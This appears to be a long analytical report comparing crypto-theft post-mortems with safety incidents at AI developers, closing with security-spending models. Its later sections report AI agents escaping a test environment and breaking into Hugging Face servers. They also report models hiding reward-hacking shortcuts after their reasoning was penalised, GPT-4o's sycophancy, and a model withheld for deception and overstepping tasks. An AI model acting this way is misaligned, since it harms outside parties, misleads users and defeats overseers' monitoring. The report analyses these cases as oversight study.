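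The compilers of these datasets also don't report what companies spend on protecting keys, checking transactions or monitoring withdrawals, though there are scattered figures for bounties and audits. If the industry spends ten times as much on securing code as on securing operations, larger operational losses could mean that the code spending works, that the operational spending is too low, or both.

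Most totals also include stolen money that was later frozen or returned. Sypalo and Syrotin found that victims got back 10.9 percent of the value stolen in the first half of 2026, up from 4.6 percent a year earlier.

Counts of incidents depend on how hard people look. DefiLlama (2026) listed just over 140 exploits for the year in early July, and its database showed 320 incidents by the end of October. Thefts may have become much more frequent, but DefiLlama may also have added older cases, and Protos notes that AI tools help researchers spot small thefts they once would have missed. CertiK's total barely changed between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, because a fall in phishing cases offset a 32 percent rise in all other cases. Totals for recent periods also tend to grow after they are first published. Batycka's *$2.1b in crypto lost to hacks and exploits* reported TRM Labs' first count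 for the first half of 2025 as 75 thefts worth $2.1 billion, and TRM Labs now counts 83 worth $2.3 billion.

These lists probably undercount operational failures, as the ten cases do, because victims can keep some of them secret. An exchange that loses $2 million to a dishonest employee can replace the money and say nothing. Beosin excludes undisclosed internal theft. The gap in the number of incidents is therefore probably smaller than these lists suggest, though an exchange would find it much harder to hide a loss large enough to change the dollar totals.

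## Which safeguards would have stopped each theft

In the table below, time to detection is the time between the first large transfer and when the victim noticed it. Some values are only upper limits.

| Theft | Loss | Way in | Source of authority | Failed safeguard | Time to detection | Cheapest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wormhole | $320 million | None needed | Faulty rule that accepted a fake signature check | Guardians' signatures | Within hours | Install the January update promptly |
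| Ronin | $620 million | Phishing of one employee | Five valid signatures | Five-of-nine approval | 6 days | Cancel Sky Mavis's old permission to sign for Axie DAO |
| Nomad | $190 million | None needed | Faulty rule that accepted unproven messages | Audit and tests | Within hours | Test that the contract rejects unproven messages |
| Bybit | $1.5 billion | Supplier's laptop | Signatures from misled staff | Three-of-six approval | Within hours | Compare the transaction's hash with one calculated separately |
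| Cetus | $223 million | None needed | Overflow error | Overflow check and audits | Under 30 minutes | Test the check at its limit |
| Balancer | $121 million | None needed | Rounding error | Audits | Minutes | Follow up the 2021 rounding warning with tests |
| Drift | $285 million | Fake trading firm | Approvals from misled council members | Two-of-five approval and withdrawal limits | Under 2 hours or so | Set a 24-hour timelock |
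| KelpDAO | $292 million | Supplier's laptop | Signature from a deceived verifier | Use of several data sources | Under 90 minutes | Require a second verifier with its own data |
| Bitget | $387 million | Flaw in a supplier's security product | Forged orders that the exchange signed | Risk checks on withdrawals | 7 minutes | Let the existing alarm stop the signing machines |
| Binance | $6.3 billion | Fake job interview | Forged orders that the exchange signed | Laptop security and controls on new programs | Minutes | Require a second engineer to approve new programs in the wallet systems |

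### What the thefts have in common

The approvals at Ronin, Bybit and Drift were not independent, so a thief who broke into or deceived a single organization could get all of them. KelpDAO required only one approval, and the systems at Bitget and Binance paid out without any second approval.

There is much less evidence that old permissions are a common cause. Only the Ronin theft clearly fits, because it involved a permission that nobody cancelled after it stopped being useful. The Drift theft partly fits because the thief used durable signatures, but those were at most two days old. Removing old permissions is still worth doing because it takes so little effort.

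None of the ten had a limit on large payments that held. KelpDAO's contract released 99.8 percent of its rsETH in response to one message. A limit works by giving people time to react, so its value depends on how quickly they do:

largest loss = daily limit × number of days until someone stops the theft

If each bridge had been able to pay out at most 10 percent of its original balance per day, KelpDAO would have lost about $29 million instead of $292 million. The Ronin theft went unnoticed for six days, so Ronin would still have lost about $370 million of its $620 million.

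But the ten thefts were chosen for their size, and a working limit usually keeps a theft too small to make such a list. That is partly why none of the ten had a working limit. The argument for limits rests on the arithmetic and on cases where something did interrupt a theft.

### Alarms that did not reach the signing machines

Bitget noticed its theft quickly but still lost almost everything the thief tried to take. According to the timeline in FintecDaily's *Bitget遭3.88亿美元黑客攻击* (2026), the attacker first sent 0.84 ether and 93 units of Tron's coin, too little to trigger an alarm. Large transfers began 27 minutes later. Seven minutes after that, a system that checks payments against the exchange's records found a large mismatch, and Bitget automatically blocked all withdrawal requests.

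The block stopped customers but not the thief, who was writing forged orders directly into the wallet system, past the point where Bitget checked requests. The first round of 17 large transfers, worth about $360 million, continued for another 64 minutes. The thief took about $28 million more in a second round. Bitget stopped the signing machines 2 hours and 46 minutes after the first large transfer.

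If the mismatch alarm had stopped the machines directly, Bitget would have saved the $28 million and probably much of the $360 million, depending on how much the thieves took in the first seven minutes. Bitget's customers did not bear the loss. The exchange valued its protection fund at more than $464 million (Mascellino, 2026, *Bitget Restarts Bitcoin Withdrawals Following $387.5m Wallet Breach*).

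Five weeks later, Binance also suspended withdrawals while money kept leaving. Its post-mortem gives another reason for the delay in cancelling the attacker's delegation (Binance, 2026). The wallet used multi-party computation, which splits a private key into shares on separate machines that sign together without ever assembling the key. This makes the key very hard to steal, but Binance says it also meant that staff had no single key with which to cancel the delegation, so they had to develop a special procedure during the attack.

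That explanation seems incomplete. The signing service had just produced fifty authorizations for the attacker, so it should have been able to produce one for Binance. Perhaps Binance had already shut the service down, or no longer trusted it.

A fast halt limited the losses from a theft on BNB Chain, a blockchain associated with Binance. In October 2022 a thief took 2 million of its coins, worth about $572 million, from the bridge that Khalil's ranking calls BSC Token Hub. The operators of the network's computers suspended all transactions, and Forkast reports that only about $100 million left the chain. Faulty program logic allowed the theft, but this operational response saved more than 80 percent of the money. The halt also required the kind of central control that critics objected to when Sui's validators froze the Cetus thief's funds.

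### Cases that do not fit

Better approvals would not have stopped the Cetus or Balancer thefts, because the thieves needed nobody's approval. Wormhole had a group of approvers, but the thief bypassed them, so adding more would not have helped.

At Bybit, Drift and Cetus, the money was gone before a human team could reasonably have stopped it, so slow containment is also a poor explanation for those losses. Only an automatic limit or a compulsory delay could have worked against thefts that fast. The thefts at Nomad and Bitget, by contrast, went on for more than an hour.

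### Code that limits human mistakes

For most of the six operational failures, the easiest fix is a rule enforced by software. A smart contract has to enforce Drift's timelock and KelpDAO's second verifier, and a program has to connect Bitget's alarm to its signing machines. For most of the code flaws, the easiest fix is a step that people have to carry out. Nomad and Cetus needed to test their code before release, and Wormhole needed to install an update. Whether a theft is classed as an operational failure or a code flaw is therefore a poor guide to which team should make the fix.

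In October 2025, Paxos, the company that issues PayPal's dollar token, mistakenly created $300 trillion of it during an internal transfer. Paxos destroyed the excess within minutes. Vora and colleagues explain that the contract restricted who could create tokens but not how many. A maximum written into the contract would have rejected the instruction, whether it came from a careless employee or a thief with the employee's key.

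At Resolv, another issuer of a dollar token, the thief did have the key. Yellow's *Web3's Security Crisis In 2026* reports that in March 2026 the attacker got into the cloud system that stored a signing key, created 80 million unbacked tokens, and took about $25 million. Resolv had passed 18 audits and offered up to $500,000 for reports of flaws, but neither the audits nor the reward offer covered its cloud permissions. A firm limit on new tokens could have reduced the damage even after the attacker got into the cloud system.

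Auditors could point out missing limits like these, but Yellow reports Trail of Bits' observation that they rarely list weaknesses in who controls a contract as formal findings. In June 2025 Trail of Bits published a scale for such controls:

1. One key controls everything.
2. Several keyholders share control.
3. Different people hold different powers, and changes take effect after a delay.
4. Nobody can change the contract at all.

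Drift was still at the second level the following April. To move up the scale, the contract has to enforce the delay and someone has to watch for suspicious changes during it. The fourth level removes the risk of a stolen administrator key but also makes repairs impossible.

Readable transaction displays also need both software that translates the data into plain terms and signers who refuse to sign when the display doesn't match the transaction they intended.

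Even a separate display can be wrong. In July 2025 researchers discovered that attackers had been inserting hidden contracts into other projects' proxies during setup. The hidden contract passed calls on to the legitimate program, so everything appeared to work. It also made public ledger-viewing sites show the legitimate program's address, so a signer who checked one of those sites would have found nothing wrong. The defence was to create and set up each proxy in a single transaction at release, so that attackers could not act between the two steps.

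### How well audits, bounties and proofs work

Audits find many serious errors before release, but the Cetus and Balancer thefts show that they can also miss serious ones. Yellow says that unaudited services have roughly a 70 percent chance of being exploited in their first year, compared with 15 to 20 percent for audited ones, but it gives no source for these figures. Even if the figures are accurate, audits would not explain the whole difference, because teams that pay for audits probably also write better tests and hire more experienced developers.

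Bug bounties pay outsiders to report flaws and have the advantage of continuing after release. By Yellow's figures, Immunefi has paid more than $112 million for over 3,000 valid reports, or about $37,000 each. Smart contract flaws account for 77.5 percent of the payouts. But most of the money stolen in 2025 was taken through routes that bounty hunters cannot legally test, such as employees' laptops. Yellow is therefore too generous when it concludes that bounties are a bargain because the payouts equal only 3.3 percent of the amount stolen that year.

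Formal proof goes further than testing. A developer states a property that the contract should always have, and software tries to prove mathematically that it holds for every possible input. Such a proof could probably have caught three of the four code flaws, because the missing properties are short and obvious:

- **Nomad:** The contract never carries out a message that nobody has proven.
- **Wormhole:** The contract never accepts a record of a signature check from anywhere except the real system account.
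- **Cetus:** The overflow check rejects every number of 2^192 or more.

Balancer is a harder case for formal verification, which would have had to prove that no sequence of swaps lets a trader take out more value than they put in, allowing for fees and changing exchange rates. Certora had proved weaker properties, which held but did not prevent the theft. Even a complete proof of the code would not have prevented the thefts at KelpDAO and Drift, because the contracts did what their designers intended.

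Automated testing also has limits. Yearn Finance, an investment service, lost about $9 million in late 2025 because of an error in how it calculated shares. Yellow reports that neither static analysis, which inspects code without running it, nor fuzz testing had found the error.

### AI agents that look for contract flaws

In December 2025 Anthropic published *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits*, by Xiao, Killian and colleagues. The researchers collected 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025 and tested whether AI agents could take money from each one on a private copy of the blockchain. At least one of the ten models succeeded on 207 contracts, or 51 percent.

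The models' training data might have included accounts of some of those thefts, so the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts that thieves exploited after March 2025. Three models, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, together exploited 19 of them, taking up to $4.6 million in simulation.

Two of the models were also tested on 2,849 recently released contracts with no known flaws. Both found two new flaws, worth $3,694 to a thief. Running GPT-5 on the whole set cost $3,476, so a thief using it would have made only $218. A developer would have had to spend far less, about $1.22 to check a single contract.

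*EVMbench* (2026), from OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, uses 120 serious flaws from 40 audits to score AI agents separately on finding flaws, repairing them without breaking the contract, and exploiting them in a closed test environment. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 72.2 percent of the exploit tasks, compared with 31.9 percent for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. Agents did less well at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them, and sometimes stopped looking after finding one.

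An agent that stops after finding one flaw has a serious weakness as an auditor, but it can still carry out a theft. An attacking agent can also tell when it has succeeded because its balance rises, whereas a defending agent has no clear signal that it has found every error. Both studies used models that are now old, so their scores are best treated as minimums.

Developers can still use these tools before release, when thieves have no access to the contract. They have no such advantage with old contracts that nobody can change or pause, such as Balancer's version 5 pools. Cheap searches of those contracts help whoever runs them first, and Beosin's reports of AI-assisted attacks on obsolete code suggest that thieves are already running them.

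The visible results of AI tools so far favour thieves, though the amounts stolen are mostly small. Defenders' successes are harder to see because a flaw fixed before release never appears in a list of thefts. Investigators have not shown that AI tools found the flaws in any of the four large code-flaw cases. The tools may well help defenders more in the long run, provided that developers use them on every upgrade and keep some way to repair the flaws they find.

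### How obvious were these safeguards beforehand?

The changes in the table that take the least work look easy partly because we now know which change mattered in each theft. Suppose a company has a list of 200 sensible measures that take a week each, and has time for 50. If it chooses at random, it has a 25 percent chance of including the one that would stop the next theft. Investigators can truthfully say afterward that the missing measure would have taken a week, but the company would have needed 200 weeks to be sure of including it.

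KelpDAO used a single verifier. By Kelp's figures, nearly half of other LayerZero contracts did too, and a developer who looked at them before April 2026 would have seen no apparent trouble.

Most of the weaknesses behind these thefts were already known. Deloitte Tohmatsu compared recent attacks with existing security guidelines and found that the guidelines already addressed the major vulnerabilities. It advises companies to apply them in more detail to their own systems, with measures such as extra approvals, usage limits and automatic suspension. But general guidelines are long, and a company that tries to follow all of them still has to decide what to do first.

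A fairer test is whether someone had given the victim a specific warning. Wormhole, Nomad and Balancer had one, and Radiant's loss should have alerted Bybit. Binance had the Bitget theft, which Donnelly says happened "the same way", but that was only five weeks earlier, and the attackers had been studying Binance's engineers since June. Five weeks was little time to redesign a withdrawal system, though possibly enough to connect an alarm to the signing service. Warnings also look clearer in retrospect, because people don't write post-mortems about the ones that a company ignored without consequence.

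### Companies that had the safeguard and lost money anyway

Chainflip, a service for exchanging assets between blockchains, divided its signing key among 150 validators, required 100 of them to sign, and replaced the key every three days. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Assume it's cooked* reports that it still lost about $12 million in a transaction signed with that key. The site says it is unclear how a thief could have obtained the key. The validators may all have run the same flawed software, in which case the 150 would have been no more independent than Ronin's nine.

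Before the theft, Bitget announced a security standard with BlockSec that promised much of what it turned out to need, including real-time monitoring and preparation for incidents. In AAP's *Bitget and BlockSec Introduce the UEX Security Standard*, Bitget's chief executive, Gracy Chen, says that risks should be "identified early, isolated by design". Bitget identified the theft early, but it had not isolated the signing machines from the system that the attacker controlled.

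A safeguard can also be flawed itself. In July 2023 thieves robbed Curve Finance, an exchange whose contracts included a standard guard against outsiders calling them again in the middle of a transaction. The guard failed because of an error in older versions of the compiler, the program that turns developers' code into instructions for the blockchain. Reading Curve's own code would not have revealed the error, because the guard appeared there as intended.

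These cases are evidence against assuming a safeguard is in place because it appears in a policy or in the code. They don't show that shared keys, monitoring or guards are useless. A drill would have been a better check at Bitget. Staff could have sent a small forged order to the signing machines and seen whether the alarm stopped the next one.

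## Model failures and operational failures at AI developers

AI developers also publish post-mortems. Those published since 2025 describe faults in how a model behaved, faults in how a company ran it, and several cases that involved both. The harms range from bad advice to a break-in at another company, so nobody can total them by cause the way crypto theft losses are totaled. But the post-mortems often show which safeguard failed, and sometimes why.

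### What an AI developer has to protect

A language model consists mainly of weights, a very large file of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computers can run the model without the developer's monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Like a leaked private key, a leaked copy of the weights is beyond the owner's control. Theft of weights is also harder to notice than theft of cryptocurrency, because the original file stays where it was.

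Developers also have to guard unreleased models, including some withheld because they are good at hacking. They have to protect training runs, where one wrong setting can change how the finished model behaves. After release, a model follows a system prompt, text that the developer places ahead of every conversation, and filters and monitors block some user requests. Customers' names and conversations also pass through the developer's systems, and often through its suppliers'.

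### Adapting the four questions

Many AI incidents have no attacker, so the first two questions become how the fault began and what let it reach users or outside systems. The questions about which safeguard failed and what limited the harm stay the same.

Model-level safety covers work on how a model behaves, such as training, behavioural testing and refusals. Operational safety covers how the developer runs its models, including access control, release procedure, monitoring and incident response. The division is slightly different from the one used for the cryptocurrency cases, where the Nomad bridge's missing test counted as a failure of release procedure. A missing test of a model's behaviour counts as a gap in model-level safety, so the same lapse looks more "technical" at an AI developer.

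### Two faults that began in training

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

In the final stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and software adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that scored well. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had been restraining sycophancy.

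Suppose, for example, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores an honest answer 2 points above a flattering one, and users' ratings score the flattering one 3 points above the honest one. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight and users' ratings have the rest, the honest answer comes out 1 point ahead (1.6 minus 0.6). If the main signal's weight falls to 55 percent, the flattering answer comes out 0.25 points ahead (1.35 minus 1.1), even though both signals still score the answers the same way.

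OpenAI had several chances to catch the sycophancy before releasing the update. Its automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published rules for models discouraged it. It went ahead because the users approved. Their approval was weak evidence, because the trial partly measured the same thing as the new reward signal, which was whether people liked the answers. Bybit's three signers were not independent checks either, because they all relied on one web page.

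The company changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. It was possible because the company ran the model on its own systems and still had the old version.

Developers can also miss a fault in training even when they are looking for it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors check it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

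*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Language about cheating fell by 61 percent during training, but signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. A monitor that searched only for language about cheating would have recorded a large improvement.

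In a comparable run where the penalty was not applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in disclosure, though two small runs are not enough to estimate how large the effect would be elsewhere. The case is also hard to classify as an operational failure or a model failure. Somebody applied a penalty to the wrong text, which looks like an operational slip, but the model then cheated more and disclosed it less.

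### When the weights were not the problem

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, spent several hours bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked Grok about a player's statistics. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. Its statement in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) said that the company's review process for such changes "was circumvented".

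A review that one employee can bypass works only if employees choose to follow it. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February, so three months had passed without an effective fix. Gonzales reported for the technology site eWeek that xAI this time promised stricter review, round-the-clock monitoring and public copies of its prompts. Public copies let outsiders see what Grok is supposed to follow, but they would reveal tampering only if someone compared them with the prompt in use. Safe's signed file records had the same weakness after the Bybit theft.

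In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the complaints at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic's own account, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, traces the decline to three faults. One sent requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, and at its worst affected 16 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third involved a compiler, as the Curve theft had, and could make the system drop the most probable next word.

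The weights were fine throughout, but users could not have known that, because a badly trained model and a badly configured server can look the same from outside. Anthropic also had trouble telling them apart. Its quality tests did not detect the problems users described, and its privacy rules restricted engineers' access to the conversations that would have helped.

### Suppliers, contractors and signing keys

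In November 2025 an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, a company that analysed traffic on OpenAI's developer website. The data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account numbers, but no conversations, passwords or payment details. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI had stopped using Mixpanel by the time it told the public the next day. In December it clarified that some ChatGPT users were affected too.

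OpenAI's own systems were not breached, as the company stressed, but the customers had given their details to OpenAI. Those details amount to a list of people who build software with OpenAI's models, which would help anyone planning the kind of fake job offer that led to the Binance theft. OpenAI warned customers to expect phishing.

Two attacks on widely used developer tools came closer to OpenAI's own software. The attack on TanStack, a collection of code for building websites, affected the keys that prove OpenAI's Windows, macOS, iOS and Android applications are genuine, and OpenAI had to re-sign all of them in 2026. The attack on another tool, Axios, exposed the signing process for OpenAI's Mac applications, according to a separate company notice. OpenAI found no misuse in either case. A thief with such a key could have distributed malware that appeared to come from OpenAI, similar to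 the tampered copy of a trusted program that Binance's engineer installed. But a developer can replace a software-signing key and tell computers to reject the old one, which nobody can do with the key to a cryptocurrency address.

The most serious of these access failures involved Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and withheld from general release because of its skill at hacking. Members of an online forum were using it anyway. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. They worked out where to find the model with the help of details from an earlier breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the group had used Mythos continuously since its release about two weeks earlier and still had access.

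Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the activity extended beyond the contractor's environment, according to the technology site The Next Web. A source told Bloomberg that the group could also access other unreleased models. These accounts include no claim that anyone copied the weights. The group reportedly did not use Mythos for attacks, so its own restraint seems to have limited the harm more than any safeguard did.

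Anthropic's testers had correctly identified Mythos as dangerous, and the company had decided not to release it. Withholding the model depended on controlling who could log in. As with the internal AI tool at Binance, the weak point was access to the model rather than its behavior.

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, several AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) says the agents coordinated with one another, shared ways of breaking in, and combined several vulnerabilities. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also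 reached production credentials and some internal data.

The incident involved both model and operational failures. The models were willing to attack a real company's systems. The test environment did not contain them, and OpenAI's staff missed signs of suspicious activity that the company later said could have prompted an earlier response.

OpenAI's technical report gives some evidence about whether the model failures or the operational failures were easier to fix. According to a passage quoted by the security news site CyberScoop, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software. OpenAI also ran its automatic review system on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The company apparently had a useful safeguard but was not using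 it on the tests that most needed it.

These are OpenAI's own measurements, made after the event, and a hundredfold reduction may still not be enough. If an agent attacked an outside system in one of every 1,000 test runs, a hundredfold reduction would make that one in 100,000, and a developer running a million tests would still expect ten attacks. Getting close to zero would require better-behaved models, a test environment with no way to reach outside systems, or both.

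In the weeks after the incident, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release, which makes it harder to treat the incident as one company's lapse. A thief has to find the flaw in a smart contract, but an AI agent can look for flaws in its own restraints, so the developer has to plan for attacks that the agent starts from inside.

### A model that OpenAI held back

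OpenAI's release procedure caught a model-level fault in GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks.

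OpenAI did not make this decision in April 2025, when it released the GPT-4o update. It later promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials looked good, and in this case it did block one. The new rule may be the reason. But OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in, and by late August it was already delaying Astra while it reviewed its safety practices. A better test of the rule would be how OpenAI handles a model whose behaviour raises concerns when the company is under less scrutiny.

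| Incident | How the fault began | Failed safeguard | What limited the harm | Cheapest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Reward signals in training | Expert testers, whom OpenAI overruled | Return to the old version | Test for sycophancy before release |
| Grok, May 2025 | Unauthorized prompt change | Review of changes | Reversal of the change | Have software reject unreviewed changes |
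| Claude, August–September 2025 | Server and compiler faults | Quality tests | Many requests took unaffected routes | Run quality tests on live servers |
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Intrusion at a supplier | Supplier's access controls | Little sensitive data to take | Send the supplier no names or email addresses |
| Mythos, April 2026 | Contractor's credentials | Restricted access | The group's restraint | Accept contractors' logins only from approved machines |
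| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Agents attacked outside systems | Test environment and monitoring | Unclear | Let the review system stop test runs |
| Google's training run, reported October 2026 | Penalty applied to the wrong text | Unclear | Small run, separate from released models | Check what a penalty scores before training |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Faults in the model's behaviour | None | OpenAI withheld it | None needed |

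Half of these incidents began with a model's behaviour or training, but they are a selection, so that proportion doesn't show how common such incidents are. An operational safeguard played some part in almost every case. This is partly true by definition, because any faulty model that reaches the public must have passed through a release procedure, just as every code flaw has escaped some test.

Blaming the procedure, as with Nomad, is fairer only when someone skipped a routine check or ignored a warning. The GPT-4o case meets that standard because OpenAI's own testers had raised doubts, and the Hugging Face case does because of the missed signals. Google's run probably does not, since the mistake was less obvious and Google found it in a run that never reached the public.

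### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organization RAND, is the usual standard for judging how well weights are protected. It lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
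| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top state agency on a priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

To look convincing, the attackers in the Drift cryptocurrency theft made deposits that alone exceeded the budget for level 3. RAND considered level 5 impossible at the time and expected that reaching it would require government help.

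The forum members who used Mythos needed far less effort than that, but RAND's scale does not really cover their case, because they used the model without taking its weights. A company could protect its weights to level 4 and still let an unauthorized person use the model through a contractor's login.

### What developers now promise

Google's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale directly. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) traces the framework from its first version in May 2024 to its third in September 2025. The third version recommends a security level for each dangerous capability, ranging from level 2, for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, to level 4, for models that could automate AI research. Google makes these recommendations for the whole industry and argues that one company's precautions do little if others do not match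 them.

The framework's treatment of model failures has also changed. In November 2025 Google described its approach to misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) as "exploratory". The Gemini 4 report of October 2026 has a full chapter on loss of control, with a separate assessment of alignment.

Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard aims to stop most attackers, but it doesn't cover sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. It requires two people to authorize access to weights and, like a cap on withdrawals, limits how fast data can leave the systems that store them. If the weights took up 2 terabytes and a thief could send out 50 gigabytes a day unnoticed, copying everything would take 40 days. Ronin's staff took six days to notice the theft there, so even a team that slow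 would have plenty of time to intervene. A patient intruder who stayed undetected could still succeed, and could finish in ten days by compressing the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks every developer should do. A companion document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets out some of the company's highest-priority goals. Cheng pointed out in autumn 2026 that the roadmap had no goal for alignment. Anthropic does a great deal of alignment research, so the goal is probably missing because it is hard to set a target for alignment. A target such as "the model does not deceive us" is hard to specify and check, unlike a rule that two people must approve access.

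The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for models with "High" dangerous capability, but requires them during development only at the next level, "Critical". The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, so rules that take effect at release would have come too late.

None of the three companies appears to have published an independent assessment of which RAND level it has reached, so outsiders cannot tell whether an attacker could get around the company's announced safeguards, as happened at Bitget.

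### What stays out of the public record

Most disclosure is voluntary. xAI did not say what happened to the staff involved in the change to Grok, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. OpenAI disclosed much more about the attack on Hugging Face, and two independent firms published their own reports on the same day. However, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) lists matters that OpenAI had still not revealed. Fifteen state attorneys general had written to the company asking for details, and Alabama's had issued a subpoena two days before the reports came out.

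A California law, SB 53, has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026, usually within 15 days. The reports are confidential, and the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury.

Outsiders are also less able to verify what went wrong at an AI developer than in a cryptocurrency theft. Anyone can replay the Cetus theft from the public ledger, whereas only OpenAI can retrain GPT-4o with and without the thumbs-up signal. The Hugging Face case is unusually well documented partly because the victim was another company, which had its own logs and no reason to protect OpenAI. When a developer harms only itself, or does not realize that it has caused harm, there may be no independent account of what happened.

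Users noticed the problems with GPT-4o, Grok and Claude within days or weeks because the answers were visibly strange. A model that gave slightly biased advice, or cheated on long programming tasks without mentioning it, could go much longer without anyone complaining. Cryptocurrency records probably undercount operational failures. AI records may undercount both model failures and operational failures, and it is hard to say which undercount is larger.

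### Spending and staff

No large developer appears to publish how much money or how many staff it devotes to model-level safety and to operational safety. The best-known figure covers only model-level safety. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team studying how to control AI systems smarter than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024.

Even a company that reported its budget honestly would have difficulty dividing it between model failures and operational failures. The Gemini 4 report lists "AI control", which includes monitoring a model and preventing harmful actions, among Google's safeguards. An engineer who builds a monitor to stop agents from leaving a test environment is working on operations, but the monitor exists because the model might misbehave. Two companies with identical staff could therefore classify that engineer's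 work differently.

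## How AI developers should divide spending on safeguards

How an AI developer should divide its safety spending depends on how much risk the next dollar would remove in each area, which a share of past losses doesn't measure. Blockaid attributed 74 percent of the money stolen from crypto services in the first half of 2026 to operational failures. Putting 74 percent of safety spending into operations on that basis would be a mistake, even if AI incidents had exactly the same causes as crypto thefts.

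Suppose a company loses $9 million a year to phishing and $1 million to a software fault. Another $50,000 of staff training would prevent $20,000 of phishing losses, while a $50,000 repair would remove the fault and prevent the $1 million annual loss. The company should spend its next $50,000 on the repair, even though phishing causes 90 percent of its losses.

### How much security is worth buying

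The usual starting point for such decisions is the Gordon–Loeb model, an economic formula that Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, proposed for a company protecting a set of data:

net benefit = (v − S(z)) × L − z

Here v is the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more, and S(z) is the chance after it spends a further z. L is the loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. The company should keep spending until another dollar would reduce its expected loss by only a dollar.

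*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a guide to the model, applies this rule one million dollars at a time. Two of its hypothetical databases would each cost $100 million if breached, but one has a 20 percent chance of a breach and the other 80 percent. The guide assumes that spending works faster on the more vulnerable one. Its formulas give these results, in millions of dollars:

| Spent so far | Expected loss, 20% database | Saved by the latest million | Expected loss, 80% database | Saved by the latest million |
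|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | – | 80.0 | – |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

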